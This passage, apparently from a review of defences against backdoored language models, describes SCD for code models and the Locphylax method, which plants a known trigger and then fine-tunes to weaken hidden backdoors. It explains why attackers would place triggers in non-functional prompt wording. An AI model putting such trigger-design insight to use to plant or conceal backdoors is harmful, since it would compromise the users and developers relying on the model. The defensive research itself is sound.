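All three attacks put the trigger in non-functional wording, so they fit SCD's main assumption. The developers argue that attackers would prefer such triggers, partly because changing the functional requirements might cause the circuit to fail its tests, and partly because an attacker can't predict which requirements a user will specify. They concede that functional triggers are possible, and the extractor would keep those in the prompt.

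SCD needs two sets of predictions for every token, which adds computation to each request. The defender must also be able to change how the model chooses its tokens, which many commercial services do not allow. Using SCD with other programming languages would require a new extractor and a clear way to separate functional requirements from the rest of the prompt.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present Locphylax, a defence for language models in general. They plant a backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, which moves the model's internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors closer together. They then fine-tune the model to give normal answers, which weakens both backdoors. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original.

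Locphylax avoids the search over possible outputs because the defender already knows one trigger and doesn't need to find the attacker's. This approach fits Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing one backdoor sometimes disables another. Backdoors with a fixed output were the exception, so tests on code would have to include an attack that always inserts the same flaw.
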